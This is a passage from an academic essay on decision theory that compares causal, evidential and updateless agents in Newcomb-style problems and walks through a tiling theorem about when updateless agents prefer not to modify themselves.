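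*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) reaches the same conclusion with a prisoner's dilemma. Two identical agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A CDT agent that can rewrite itself before someone copies it will make itself cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too. If its first chance comes after the copying, the agent has the same preferences but can no longer cause a change in the copy's code by changing its own, so it leaves itself unchanged and both agents defect.

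An agent that will do well on all new predictions can still lose a lot because of a few old ones. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a case they call retro blackmail. An AI system has made a fortune on the stock market, and a researcher has a copy of its original code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays him $100 million. Being cautious, he releases it only if he is confident that the system will pay, so a system that would reliably refuse is safe. But a CDT agent that can rewrite itself only after the researcher has its code will not make itself refuse. It reasons that the researcher's forecast no longer depends on anything it does, so refusing would only turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million. An agent that expected the blackmail to come regardless might even pay $49 million to avoid becoming an agent that refuses.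 Anyone who keeps a copy of the original code can exploit this weakness, however many times the agent has rewritten itself since.

Researchers use "son of X" for whatever an agent of type X would turn itself into. Even designers who trust X's decisions have reason to care whether X is stable, rather than leaving it to decide what to become. In the timed example, the agent at 10:00 chooses well by its own standard, but that standard ignores the first million. Designers who rely on the rewrite must also work out what X will write and how the result will behave, which is harder than understanding an agent they designed themselves.

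The successor resembles a UDT agent in that it follows a plan an earlier agent chose before the later observations came in, and that agent's beliefs act as its prior. It isn't a UDT agent because the earlier agent used causal reasoning to choose the plan, and did so after the first prediction.

The result also depends on how the first predictor works. If she runs the agent's code, the agent may suspect that it is the simulated copy, as it might in counterfactual mugging. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) sets out the two cases. In the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box, so it earns the real agent $1,000,000 more than taking both. Outside the simulation, it earns $1,000 less. A CDT agent that cares about the real agent's winnings should therefore take one box if it gives a probability above 1 in 1,001 to being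 the simulation. If the predictor studies the code without running it, the agent doesn't have this reason to take one box.

### A full box in plain sight

An EDT agent would do well on this timetable. It treats its choice as evidence about both predictions, including the one made at 9:00, so it takes one box in each game and has no need to modify itself. It runs into difficulties when it can see inside the box before choosing.

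In transparent Newcomb, both boxes are transparent. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) states the rule, the predictor puts the million in the large box if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. Suppose the agent looks and sees the million. (If it had seen an empty box, it could have taken the $1,000 without breaking any condition.)

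Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) analyse this case in *Functional Decision Theory*, with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. An EDT agent that sees the million takes both boxes, because its choice cannot then be evidence about whether the million is there, and both boxes are worth $1,001,000 while one is worth $1,000,000. A CDT agent does the same. The predictor foresees this, so 99 times in 100 these agents find the large box empty and receive only $1,000.

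Before it looks, the EDT agent would prefer to be an agent that leaves the small box behind when it sees that the large one is full. Its expected winnings would then be 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, compared with 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 if it is going to take both. It would therefore pay up to $979,010 for a device that locked the small box whenever the large one was full. Soares and Fallenstein accordingly describe EDT as unstable in much the same way as CDT. However, a CDT agent won't pay for the device once the predictor has filled the boxes, whereas an EDT agent remains willing to pay until it looks.

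After seeing the million, a UDT agent still compares expected payoffs of $990,010 and $11,000, as it would have beforehand, so it takes only the large box. It would not pay for the device, because the device would only lock a box it was going to leave anyway.

Threats are a more familiar example of the same pattern. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer has a program that will publish damaging information and cost the agent $1,000,000 unless the agent sends her $1,000. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Once her letter demanding the money arrives, CDT and EDT agents pay, since $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. Earlier, both would have paid for a way to bind themselves to refuse. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) can refuse without binding itself, but does so only if the blackmailer's predictions are accurate enough. If she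 wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so the FDT agent refuses even after the letter arrives. If her error rate is above 0.1 per cent, it pays.

### Rational dispositions and rational acts

CDT and EDT agents would both choose, if asked early enough, to become agents that leave $1,000 behind. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known reason to doubt that this makes leaving the money rational. In an example from his *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him wildly irrational, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber gains nothing by making them. Parfit held that taking the drug is rational, but that what the man does under its influence is still irrational.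 On this view, the CDT agent is right to rewrite itself at 10:00, but its successor acts irrationally in the second game, even though it gets rich.

Yudkowsky and Soares themselves give an example showing that the inference does not hold in general. If a wealthy predictor paid only agents that always picked the alphabetically first action, everyone would have a reason to adopt that rule, but nobody would conclude that it was a good way to make decisions.

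They answer by assuming fairness, meaning that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will choose, however the agent arrives at the choice. They support this assumption by comparing two binding commitments. Before the forecast, a CDT agent is eager to bind itself to taking one box. But in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless and a certain lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, it would decline to bind itself to giving up smoking, because giving up would not remove the lesion. So the agent wants to bind itself in Newcomb's problem because the predictor has modelled its choice, not merely because the choice goes along with a good outcome.

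This deals with the alphabetical rule but not with Parfit's example. The robber also cares only about what his victim will do, and the man could in principle have resisted without the drug. Parfit and the defenders of UDT would agree about which disposition is more useful to have, but they disagree about whether its usefulness makes the resulting act rational.

In his 2019 critique of FDT, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed that a causal theorist can judge acts and characters separately, each by their effects. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself, defecting may then be the right act, even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. On this account, a CDT agent that wishes it were a one-boxer is not contradicting itself, because which act is best and which character is best are different questions.

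MacAskill also described a case in which the updateless answer looks terrible. An agent must take one of two boxes, Left or Right, and Right costs $100. A predictor put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right on seeing the bomb, and otherwise left it empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent sees the bomb, is alone in the universe, and will never deal with a predictor again. FDT recommends taking Left, which kills the agent. Judged in advance, a policy of taking Left saves $100 almost every time and carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death, so it is better unless the agent values its life at more than $10²⁶. But an agent that sees the bomb knows it is in the rare case where the policy kills it. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* retells the story and recasts such theories as theories of commitment. They would then specify what an agent should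 become before it sees the boxes, and leave open what it should do afterwards.

Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) describes a similar problem about an agent's own existence. A man is certain that having a child would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having the child, although he already exists whatever he decides.

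Schwarz also pointed out that someone building an agent to resist blackmail could keep CDT and change the agent's desires. A CDT agent that hated giving in to threats would be just as safe. Likewise, in the rewrite at 10:00, the agent could give its successor a strong dislike of opening the transparent box in the second game instead of a new decision theory. Everitt and colleagues similarly observe that in their model without self-modification, every policy is optimal for some utility function. The CDT agent at 10:00 therefore prefers certain behaviour, and this preference is weak evidence for any one theory of why that behaviour is right.

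Schwarz states the principle behind these cases in a discussion of planning: if it is rational to choose a plan, it is also rational to follow it at each later point. He finds that an attractive form of CDT violates this principle in a multi-stage variant of Newcomb's problem. One can respond by giving up either that form of CDT or the principle. Parfit's view of the robber amounts to giving up the principle.

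### Keeping to a plan

Several philosophers defended the principle, or something close to it, before UDT existed. David Gauthier argued that a person may rationally carry out a plan even when some other action now looks better. Soares and Fallenstein credit his 1994 work with the idea of choosing a whole policy. But Gauthier required that the person still expect to do better by carrying out the plan than if they had never adopted it. An agent that leaves the small box in transparent Newcomb meets this condition, since it has a million dollars that it would almost certainly not have had otherwise. The agent that sees a bomb in Left does not, and neither does an agent that pays Omega after losing the toss in counterfactual mugging. Someone who can't accept UDT's answer in the bomb case but would willingly leave the $1,000 may be closer to Gauthier than to UDT.

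Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book on rationality over time. A resolute agent carries out a plan because it chose the plan, even if it would choose differently when starting afresh. He contrasted this with a sophisticated agent, which foresees that it will be tempted and either settles for a worse plan or pays to restrain itself. If an EDT agent buys the locking device for $10,000, its expected winnings in transparent Newcomb fall from $990,010 to $980,010. A resolute agent leaves the small box alone without the device and keeps the $10,000. Only an agent that can carry out its resolutions has this advantage, so a person who doubts their own resolve may be wise to buy the device.

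Some philosophers had argued that if a decision rule leads to disaster only when the agent cannot bind itself, the disaster does not count against the rule. In "Binding and Its Consequences" (2010), Christopher Meacham showed that this defense of the standard theories has surprising consequences in other debates about rational choice, and suggested rejecting it. Without the defense, the first game, in which the agent could not bind itself in time, would count against CDT, and the full box would count against EDT. Soares and Fallenstein put the procedure Meacham considered in the same class as Dai's.

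Some defenders of UDT go further and reject MacAskill's separation of the two questions. They argue that "the agent sees a million dollars and may take one box or two" does not describe a decision problem, because it gives only the agent's beliefs and options. A full description must also specify how an agent with a given decision procedure ends up in the situation, so that we can compare the results of different procedures. If the predictor never errs, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing a full one never sees a full one. No agent that follows EDT's recommendation to take both therefore ever collects the $1,001,000 that doing so appears to yield. When we compare procedures this way, the agents that take one box earn more.

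This comparison is fair only if the agents have accurate beliefs about their situation. The smoking case doesn't meet this condition for CDT. It assumes that smoking is evidence of the lesion, but in a population of CDT agents who all prefer smoking, everyone smokes, so smoking is not evidence of the lesion. Transparent Newcomb does meet the condition, because any agent that really sees a full box is right to believe that it is full.

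However, the predictor may consult the agent's procedure about a full box that does not exist. If we also required accurate beliefs in these imagined cases, the agent would be entitled to believe only that it seems to see a million dollars and that it may exist only in the predictor's imagination. An updateful agent with that belief can choose well, much as a CDT agent can when it suspects it is a simulation. The argument therefore supports UDT only if we do not impose this requirement. Its defenders prefer not to impose it because it seems to exclude many problems with powerful predictors.

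Another argument is that an agent's decisions should serve a common purpose. If following a theory means spending money in the morning to restrain itself in the afternoon, the agent is working against itself. This argument is persuasive when the agent wants the same thing all day. But an agent might care only about what happens in the actual world, whichever world that turns out to be. Once it learns how Omega's coin landed, refusing to pay is consistent with that purpose, and its earlier self has less reason to object.

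As these defenders admit, UDT also needs a prior, which the other theories do without. An EDT agent can choose with its present beliefs, and a CDT agent needs only some causal information in addition. The decision problem does not provide the prior, so UDT can identify the best procedure for a given problem only after somebody supplies one, and it does not pick out one procedure that is best in every problem. It is also unclear what the prior should contain, for example which mathematical truths should count as known.

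### Building an updateless agent, or becoming one

Whoever builds a UDT agent has to choose its prior, and that choice can make the agent lose money. Suppose an engineer already knows that Omega's coin has landed on the losing side. If she builds an agent whose prior gives each side a probability of one half, it will pay Omega for the sake of an outcome she knows did not happen. If she did not know how the coin had landed, she would want the agent to pay. Her reason for wanting an updateless agent applies to what she has yet to learn, and gives her no obvious reason to make the agent disregard what she already knows.

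Some critics of UDT reject a common argument that, since capable agents would choose to stop updating as soon as they could, we may as well build them updateless from the start. An agent that stops updating today keeps everything it has learned so far. But an agent that starts from a much broader prior, one that covers every world mathematics can describe, may keep making sacrifices for worlds its builders know they do not live in. More evidence will not change this, because the agent always evaluates its policies using that same prior.

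These critics want an agent to keep updating at least until it knows as much as its designers. One way to ensure this is to prevent it from rewriting itself until then. The critics accept that the agent would not tile during that period, since it would change itself if it could. They also consider an agent that trusts only its designers to modify its code, and a UDT agent with a prior chosen to make it wary of self-modification. A defender of UDT could agree to much of this by giving the agent its designers' current beliefs as a prior. The two sides would then disagree mainly about how much the agent should learn before it fixes its prior.

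A person thinking of adopting UDT can likewise start from what they believe on the day they decide. The benefits would probably be small, because few people meet a predictor who can foresee their choices well enough for ordinary updating to leave them worse off. People also cannot rewrite themselves at 10:00 and rely on the result at noon, so anyone who makes such a commitment has to allow for the chance of breaking it.

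## Choosing the whole policy at once

A UDT 1.1 agent seems to have no reason to rewrite itself, since a rewrite could at best install the policy it has already chosen. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) presents this only as a conjecture, because he knew of no theorem showing that UDT tiles. Demski and colleagues published one the following March. Its proof is a few lines long and relies mostly on the definitions.

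### Self-modifying actions and effective policies

In the model, each observation has a fixed list of possible actions. Some of these actions are self-modifying, which means they fix how the agent will respond to some other observation. Each self-modifying action *a* comes with a set, mod(*a*), of observation-action pairs, which are the responses it forces. A real program would edit its source code, and its new responses would follow from the edit. Demski and colleagues work with the responses directly because this is simpler.

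The list of actions can't include every possible change of policy. An agent with two observations and ten actions for each has 100 policies. If it also had a separate action for installing each of those policies, it would have 110 actions for each observation and 12,100 policies, so it would need still more actions, without end. A self-modifying action in the model can install a fixed policy, such as "pay Omega if asked", but it can't base the new policy on the agent's present one, as "do the opposite of what I was going to do" would require.

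Every self-modifying action *a* has a counterpart, written *â*, that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. If a robot can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, the counterpart is to pretend to use the iron so convincingly that no observer could tell the difference.

To find out how a self-modifying policy would really make the agent behave, Demski and colleagues remove its modifications one by one. If the policy π prescribes the self-modifying action *a* on observation *o*, they replace it with a policy called elim(π, *o*, *a*), which gives these responses:

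- on observation *o*, the counterpart *â*;
- on any observation covered by mod(*a*), the response that *a* would have forced;
- on every other observation, whatever π prescribes.

Repeating the step until the new policy contains no self-modifying actions gives the effective policy, eff(π), which has the same outward behaviour as π.

Suppose the robot will play the version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $10 after heads and pays $100 after tails if the robot would have paid. The robot must plan for two observations. In the morning, before the toss, it can rest, rewire itself or pretend to rewire itself. If Omega later asks for the money, the robot can pay or refuse, unless it has rewired itself, which forces it to pay.

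In the policy "rewire in the morning, then refuse", removing the modification replaces "rewire" with "pretend" and "refuse" with "pay". No self-modifying action is left, so the effective policy is "pretend, then pay". The robot's plan to refuse makes no difference because the new wiring has overridden it by the time Omega asks. Omega predicts what the robot would actually do, so it counts the robot as one that pays. If soldering and pretending cost nothing, the six policies compare as follows.

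| Policy | Effective policy | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Rest, then pay | Rest, then pay | $45 |
| Rest, then refuse | Rest, then refuse | $0 |
| Pretend, then pay | Pretend, then pay | $45 |
| Pretend, then refuse | Pretend, then refuse | $0 |
| Rewire, then pay | Pretend, then pay | $45 |
| Rewire, then refuse | Pretend, then pay | $45 |

The method works only if the removals eventually end and lead to the same policy in any order. They would never end if a morning action forced a self-modifying action in the afternoon and the afternoon action forced the morning one, because each removal would bring back the modification that the previous one had taken out. The order would matter if two modifications forced different responses to the same observation, because the policy would keep the response forced by whichever modification was removed last.

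Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring each decision problem to offer only actions that give a single, definite effective policy. This introduces a kind of time order, since an agent cannot, for example, change something it has already done. They otherwise keep time and causation out of the model, in the spirit of UDT, but say they are not convinced they have handled this in the best way.

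### The theorem

The theorem rests on an assumption called Policy Fairness: if two policies have the same effective policy, the agent gives them the same expected utility. In symbols, if eff(π₁) = eff(π₂), then

E*ₚ*(*u* | π\* = π₁) = E*ₚ*(*u* | π\* = π₂)

Demski and colleagues prove that under this assumption, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. For any self-modifying policy πₘ, the effective policy eff(πₘ) contains no modifications, so eff(eff(πₘ)) is just eff(πₘ). This means πₘ and eff(πₘ) have the same effective policy, and by Policy Fairness they have the same expected utility. Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative that does not modify the agent.

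A self-modifying policy can still be better than some alternatives. For the robot, rewiring is worth $45 more than resting and then refusing to pay. But it is worth no more than resting and then paying, which the robot can do without modifying itself.

Unlike the earlier theorem about realistic agents, this theorem applies to problems with predictors. Policy Fairness allows observations and payoffs to depend on the agent's entire effective policy, including responses it never has to give. The two predictors who scanned an agent at 9:00 and 11:00 meet this condition, because each filled her boxes according to what the agent would actually do at noon. A UDT 1.1 agent expects $2,000,000 from taking one box in each game, and it would expect the same amount if it rewrote itself at 10:00 to do so.

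### Ties and unreliable modifications

An agent that does not prefer to modify itself may still do so if it is indifferent. Four of the robot's six policies tie at $45, and two of those four involve rewiring. UDT 1.1 picks one of the best policies but does not specify which. By its own standards, the robot loses nothing by rewiring itself. Its designers may disagree if they care about something its utility function leaves out, such as whether they can still understand its circuits.

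The designers could have the robot break ties in favour of policies that leave it unmodified. A small cost for rewiring would have the same effect. If rewiring used ten cents' worth of solder and pretending used none, both rewiring policies would be worth $44.90 and the robot would choose one of the other two. Strictly speaking, this breaks Policy Fairness, since the same outward behaviour now has two different values. But the conclusion still holds, because the proof requires only that a self-modifying policy never be worth more than its effective policy.

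The model also assumes that every modification is certain to work. This seems harmless when a failed modification would only damage the agent, since the risk is another reason for the agent not to modify itself. The assumption matters more when an unreliable modification would be useful. Suppose the robot chooses heads or tails against an opponent who predicts its policy perfectly. She wins a dollar from the robot if she matches its choice and pays it a dollar if she doesn't, so every fixed policy loses. If the robot could solder a connection that came out as heads half the time, and the opponent could not foresee the result, it would break even on average. It would then strictly prefer to modify itself, unless it could toss a coin instead.

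Demski and colleagues call all the results in their paper "mathematical sketches" and offer them for others to develop. That description fits this theorem's model better than its proof, which is complete if one accepts the definitions and Policy Fairness.

### Fairness

Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable because, as Demski and colleagues put it, the environment could simply punish tiling. For example, a being might give $1,000,000 to every agent that has rewritten its code by noon and nothing to any other. Any agent that wants money and knows about the offer would then rewrite its code, whatever decision theory it follows. A theorem that covered this case would have to show that agents prefer less money to more.

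They consider it fair to penalise an agent for walking east, because it could have walked in another direction, but unfair to penalise it for running on a particular kind of processor, for being written in C++ rather than Python, or for the details of how it thinks. Policy Fairness extends this to modification, so hard-wiring a response in advance and working it out when the time comes count as two ways of arriving at the same behaviour.

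A related attempt at a tiling result, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, also requires a fair environment. In its example of an unfair environment, a predictor penalises whatever sequence of actions an expected utility maximiser selects. An agent that chose the same sequence by another method would escape the penalty, so the maximiser has a reason to change how it selects its actions. The post concludes that something like the fairness condition seems necessary.

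Those predictors are contrived, but some ordinary features of the world also violate Policy Fairness. Thinking takes time and energy. If the robot would drain a dollar's worth of battery working out how to answer Omega, and a soldered connection would give the same answer for free, rewiring leaves it a dollar better off. Other agents may find some designs easier to check than others. A trading partner who can verify a short rule such as "always deliver after payment", but cannot follow a long calculation that leads to the same deliveries, will deal only with the agent that has the rule. In both cases, the agent gains by fixing in place what it would have done anyway. This seems fairly benign because its behaviour stays the same, but it is still a strict preference for self-modification, which the theorem rules out only by assumption.

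Policy Fairness is also a condition on the agent's beliefs, because its expected utilities come from the agent's prior. An agent that mistakenly believes in the being with the million dollars will still rewrite itself.

### Binding oneself early and deciding later

A more serious difficulty arises when an agent's choices are evidence about what other agents do. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes Alice and Bob, who each build a successor that will decide whether to pay $1 so that the other side receives $10. Each can build either a machine that never pays or an updateless machine that evaluates its options with its builder's prior. Two updateless machines would almost certainly make the same decision. Alice thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Bob will build an updateless machine, and she believes that her choice of machine is no evidence about his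 choice or about what his machine will do. Neither side learns anything about the other's choice before acting.

If Alice builds the updateless machine, it will treat its own payment as a sign that Bob's machine pays too, if Bob's is also updateless. Paying is then worth −$1 + 0.5 × $10 = $4 and refusing is worth about nothing, so the machine pays. But Alice expects to receive the same amount from Bob's machine whichever machine she builds, so she builds the one that never pays, which saves her $1.

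Alice follows EDT in this example, but a commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argued that an updateless agent has the same problem with its own later self. The later self's decision may correlate with facts that the earlier self's decision does not. From the earlier self's point of view, letting the later self act on those correlations is bad. The commenter therefore thought the conjecture that UDT tiles was probably false.

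We can see where the theorem's assumption fails by treating Alice and her machine as a single UDT 1.1 agent at two moments. Suppose that Bob's machine, if it is updateless, will pay unless Alice's later self would freely decide to refuse. Suppose also that Alice's binding herself to refuse is no evidence about Bob's machine, and that pretending to bind herself makes no difference to anyone.

| Policy | Expected value |
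|---|---|
| Leave the code alone, then pay | 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4 |
| Leave the code alone, then refuse | $0 |
| Bind oneself to refuse | 0.5 × $10 = $5 |

Alice's policy of binding herself has the effective policy "pretend to bind oneself, then refuse", which is worth nothing. Policy Fairness requires a policy and its effective policy to have equal value, but Alice values binding herself at $5, so she strictly prefers to modify herself.

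Demski replied that a tiling argument always depends on assumptions, so it is better to find out under what conditions a design tiles than whether it does. He had not fully analysed the example, but he thought one could exclude it by assuming that an action has the same correlations as an earlier self-modification that enforces it. He admitted that this was a big assumption, but he expected to need one of that sort to justify UDT. In his view, a fair environment does not respond to whether an agent reaches its behaviour by binding itself early or by deciding later.

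The reader agreed that the assumption would probably defeat the counterexample, but doubted that it holds in practice. A person might decide whether to program an early AI system to take a certain action, or the system might make the same decision itself a thousand years later, as a superintelligence running on a computer the size of Jupiter. The person's decision seems likely to correlate mostly with those of other people and other evolved species, and the superintelligence's mostly with those of other superintelligences. If so, binding the system in advance and letting it decide for itself have very different implications for what others will do.

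Demski treats results proved under such assumptions as sanity checks that a decision theory behaves well in the easier cases. He would look at the harder cases separately. If UDT did not tile there but still chose its successor reasonably, he would count that as a success. He also thinks it plausible that UDT needs to be generalised, though he expects that a generalised version would still require an assumption that excludes this example.

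The example's importance depends on how closely the earlier and later decisions resemble each other. Suppose Bob is also a UDT 1.1 agent, runs the same calculation as Alice and has the same options. If Alice binds herself to refuse, she should expect that Bob has bound himself too, which makes the policy worth nothing. Leaving her code alone and paying is worth $9, because Bob's side also pays. Alice no longer has a reason to bind herself, because her early choice now has the same correlations as her later one. Policy Fairness is therefore most plausible for an agent deciding about itself a few minutes from now, and least plausible for one deciding about a much more capable successor.

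### The Vingean objection

A UDT 1.1 agent settles every response in a single maximisation, so its successor has no judgement to exercise. Even in a fair environment, then, the theorem does not show that the agent trusts its successor's judgement, and Demski and colleagues call the result "not very satisfying" for this reason. They note that it makes little difference whether the agent saves the answer or repeats the whole calculation each time it acts. A later self that repeats it gets the same policy, and the agent does no significant reasoning about other versions of itself at either time.

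The Vingean objection is that choosing a policy in advance avoids the problem of trust only by assuming that the agent can compute every later choice now. This assumption is unrealistic even for very simple agents. Suppose an agent receives ten signals in a row, each either 0 or 1, and then chooses between two actions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible records of the signals. A policy assigns one of the two actions to each record, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. A computer that compared a billion billion policies every second would need about 10²⁹⁰ seconds to compare them all, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

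Often, the agent's action after one record never affects its payoff after another. It can then find the best response to each record separately, which means making 1,024 choices between two actions. Such an agent doesn't need to choose its whole policy at once, since choosing one response at a time gives the same result. Choosing responses separately can fail in problems like the two-button case, for which Dai introduced UDT 1.1. With a hundred signals instead of ten, the table would also need about 1.3 × 10³⁰ responses, one for each possible record, which is more than any computer could store.

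A short table can be just as hard to fill in. A policy for one difficult chess position has a single entry, but finding the best move may take hours of calculation. An agent that has to choose the entry in advance must do that work before it knows whether the position will arise. Agents with limited time leave most of this work until they need it. Demski and colleagues likewise say that powerful agents in general will realistically have to do some new work to decide what to do when they face a situation.

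The theorem therefore leaves out a common reason for improving a program. Programmers usually rewrite a chess program to find better moves, which they could not have listed themselves. In the theorem, a self-modifying action can only put particular responses in place. The agent has already worked out which responses are best, so it would gain nothing from a modification that let it search two moves deeper.

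One could model later thinking by treating its results as further observations. The agent's policy would then specify what to do for each belief it might later come to hold. In an imagined dialogue in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski points out that to consider every way its later beliefs might turn out, the earlier agent has to fit those beliefs inside its own. This is difficult if the later beliefs are as extensive as its present ones, and a successor that knows more will have more extensive beliefs. The other speaker suggests that updating on the new beliefs when they arrive may take less work than planning for all of them. Demski accepts this as one way to think about the problem, but worries that it makes UDT look like a perfect ideal that real agents can only approximate.

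The theorem removes one motive for self-modification. The CDT and EDT agents in Newcomb's problem and its variants wanted to rewrite themselves because they expected to make choices later that they did not want now. A UDT 1.1 agent in a fair environment never expects this, because it judges the later choice from the same prior and as part of the same plan. But because a UDT 1.1 agent has settled every choice in advance, the theorem does not show how an agent could trust a successor whose choices it cannot foresee, as the proof-based agents needed to do. Demski and colleagues consider UDT 1.0 more promising in this respect, since it chooses each response while still uncertain how it will choose the others.

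## Trusting later choices that are not known in advance

A UDT 1.0 agent chooses its response to the present observation and decides its other responses only when they are needed. To evaluate a present action, it has to predict what it will do later, much as it would predict another agent's choices. If it expects to choose badly later, it may prefer to commit to that later response now.

### An agent that would rather bind itself

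In the two-button case, the agent gets $10 for two green presses, $5 for two red and nothing for one of each. Its prior probability of pressing green on the other turn is *q*. Suppose that on the first turn it can also press green and solder a connection that makes it press green on the second. If *q* is 1/4, its options compare as follows.

| Action on the first turn | Expected value |
|---|---|
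| Press red | $5 × 3/4 = $3.75 |
| Press green | $10 × 1/4 = $2.50 |
| Press green and pretend to solder | $10 × 1/4 = $2.50 |
| Press green and solder | $10 |

The agent solders, and it would pay up to $6.25 for the chance. It ends up with the pair of responses that UDT 1.1 would have chosen. Demski and colleagues accept that such coordination problems give a UDT 1.0 agent a reason to modify itself towards UDT 1.1. A theorem that the agent has no such reason must therefore exclude these problems.

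Their first theorem for UDT 1.0 does so with an assumption called Policy Coordination. Let σ be the policy the agent actually follows, and let π be any policy that its prior rates at least as highly. The assumption is that each response in π, taken alone, must also rate at least as highly as the response in σ to the same observation. In symbols, if

E*ₚ*(*u* | π\* = π) ≥ E*ₚ*(*u* | π\* = σ)

then for every observation *o*,

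E*ₚ*(*u* | π\*(*o*) = π(*o*)) ≥ E*ₚ*(*u* | π\*(*o*) = σ(*o*))

Policy Coordination is false for the agent when *q* is 1/4, even without a soldering iron. Pressing green twice is the better policy, but the agent values a single green press less than a single red one, so the agent cannot reach that policy by improving one response at a time.

Policy Coordination and Policy Fairness together imply that a UDT 1.0 agent never ranks a self-modifying action above all the actions that leave it unmodified. Suppose it did so on some observation, so that its policy σ included that self-modifying action. By Policy Fairness, the effective policy eff(σ) has the same expected utility as σ, so by Policy Coordination, each response in eff(σ) is worth at least as much as the corresponding response in σ. But the responses in eff(σ) do not modify the agent, so at least one action that leaves it unmodified is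 at least as good as the self-modifying action, which contradicts the supposition.

Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with this proof because the agent's trust in itself depends on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good. The button example shows how strong this assumption is. If *q* is 0.9, an agent without a soldering iron would press green on both turns and get the full $10. An agent with one still solders, because a free green press is worth only $9 to it. Policy Coordination fails again, since pretending to solder and then pressing green is worth $10 as a policy, while pretending to solder is worth $9 as a single response. Once soldering is an option, the assumption holds only when *q* is 1, which means the agent is already certain that it will press green.

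### A robot at a fork

The next theorem is meant to derive the agent's confidence from what the agent knows about its own decision procedure. It needs five assumptions, which are easier to follow with an example. A robot is about to leave its base and has room for either a map or a lamp. Later it will reach a fork and take either a road or a tunnel. It will not remember what it packed, so it will make the same observation at the fork whichever item it packed. The robot's prior gives these expected utilities.

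| | Takes the road later | Takes the tunnel later |
|---|---|---|
| Packs the map now | 10 | 6 |
| Packs the lamp now | 8 | 7 |

While packing, the robot can also solder a connection that settles which way it will go at the fork.

Let *o* be the present observation and *o*′ the later one. Write V(*a*) for the expected utility of doing *a* now, V′(*b*) for that of doing *b* later, and V(*a*, *b*) for that of doing both:

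V(*a*) = E*ₚ*(*u* | π\*(*o*) = *a*)

V′(*b*) = E*ₚ*(*u* | π\*(*o*′) = *b*)

V(*a*, *b*) = E*ₚ*(*u* | π\*(*o*) = *a* and π\*(*o*′) = *b*)

The robot could pick its later response in two ways. It could consider that response alone and take the one with the highest V′(*b*), which is what UDT 1.0 does. Call the result *L*. Or it could find the best present action to go with each later response, and pick the later response that belongs to the best pair. Call this *J*:

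*L* = argmax over *b* of V′(*b*)

*J* = argmax over *b* of (max over *a* of V(*a*, *b*))

Here and below, *a* ranges over the present actions that do not modify the agent. Both *L* and *J* are descriptions, like "the tallest person in the room". The robot can reason about "whichever way I pick at the fork" before it knows which way that is.

Limited Self-Modification restricts each self-modifying action *m* to a single change. The action fixes one response, *f*, to one observation other than the present one, and *f* may not itself be a self-modifying action:

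mod(*m*) = {(*o*′, *f*)}, where *o*′ ≠ *o*

This prevents chains in which one modification forces another.

Fine-Grained Fairness applies the idea behind Policy Fairness to one response at a time. If *m̂* is the action that looks like *m* from outside but changes nothing, then

V(*m*) = V(*m̂*, *f*)

For the robot, soldering itself to take the tunnel must be worth exactly as much as pretending to solder and then taking the tunnel. This assumption fails in the case of Alice and Bob, where binding herself to refuse was worth more to Alice than pretending to bind herself and then refusing.

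Knowledge of Decision Procedure requires the agent to be certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 when the later observation arrives:

*p*(π\*(*o*′) = *L*) = 1

The agent does not need to know what *L* will be. Similarly, a person can be certain that they will vote for whichever candidate they judge best on the day without knowing who that will be.

Action Coordination requires certainty that the two ways of picking a later response agree:

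*p*(*L* = *J*) = 1

The road is the better choice at the fork whatever the robot has packed, so *L* and *J* are both the road. In the two-button case with *q* at 1/4, red looks better when one press is considered alone, but green looks better when the pair is considered together, so the assumption fails.

An earlier version of the theorem, in an appendix, has the stronger requirement that learning one response must never change which response is best elsewhere. The two-button case violates this whatever *q* is, because green is best matched with green, and red with red. Action Coordination improves on this requirement because it allows the case when *q* is above 1/3 and both calculations favour green.

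The remaining assumption is Faith in Joint Argmax:

max over *a* of V(*a*, *J*) ≥ max over *b* of (max over *a* of V(*a*, *b*))

The right-hand side is the expected utility of the best pair of actions the agent could name, which is 10 for the robot. The left-hand side is the expected utility when the agent chooses a present action and supposes only that it will later do whatever *J* turns out to be. The assumption is that the left-hand side is at least as large as the right. Demski and colleagues state it for every set of present actions, but the proof needs it only for actions that do not modify the agent.

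### The proof line by line

One modification the robot should reject is to pack the map and solder itself to take the tunnel. The proof starts with the expected utility of this modification and moves through a series of quantities, each at least as large as the one before.

| | Quantity | Value for the robot | Relation to the line above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V(*m*) | 6 | |
| 2 | V(*m̂*, *f*) | 6 | Equal, by Limited Self-Modification and Fine-Grained Fairness |
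| 3 | max over *a* of V(*a*, *f*) | 7 | At least as large, because *m̂* is one of the actions compared |
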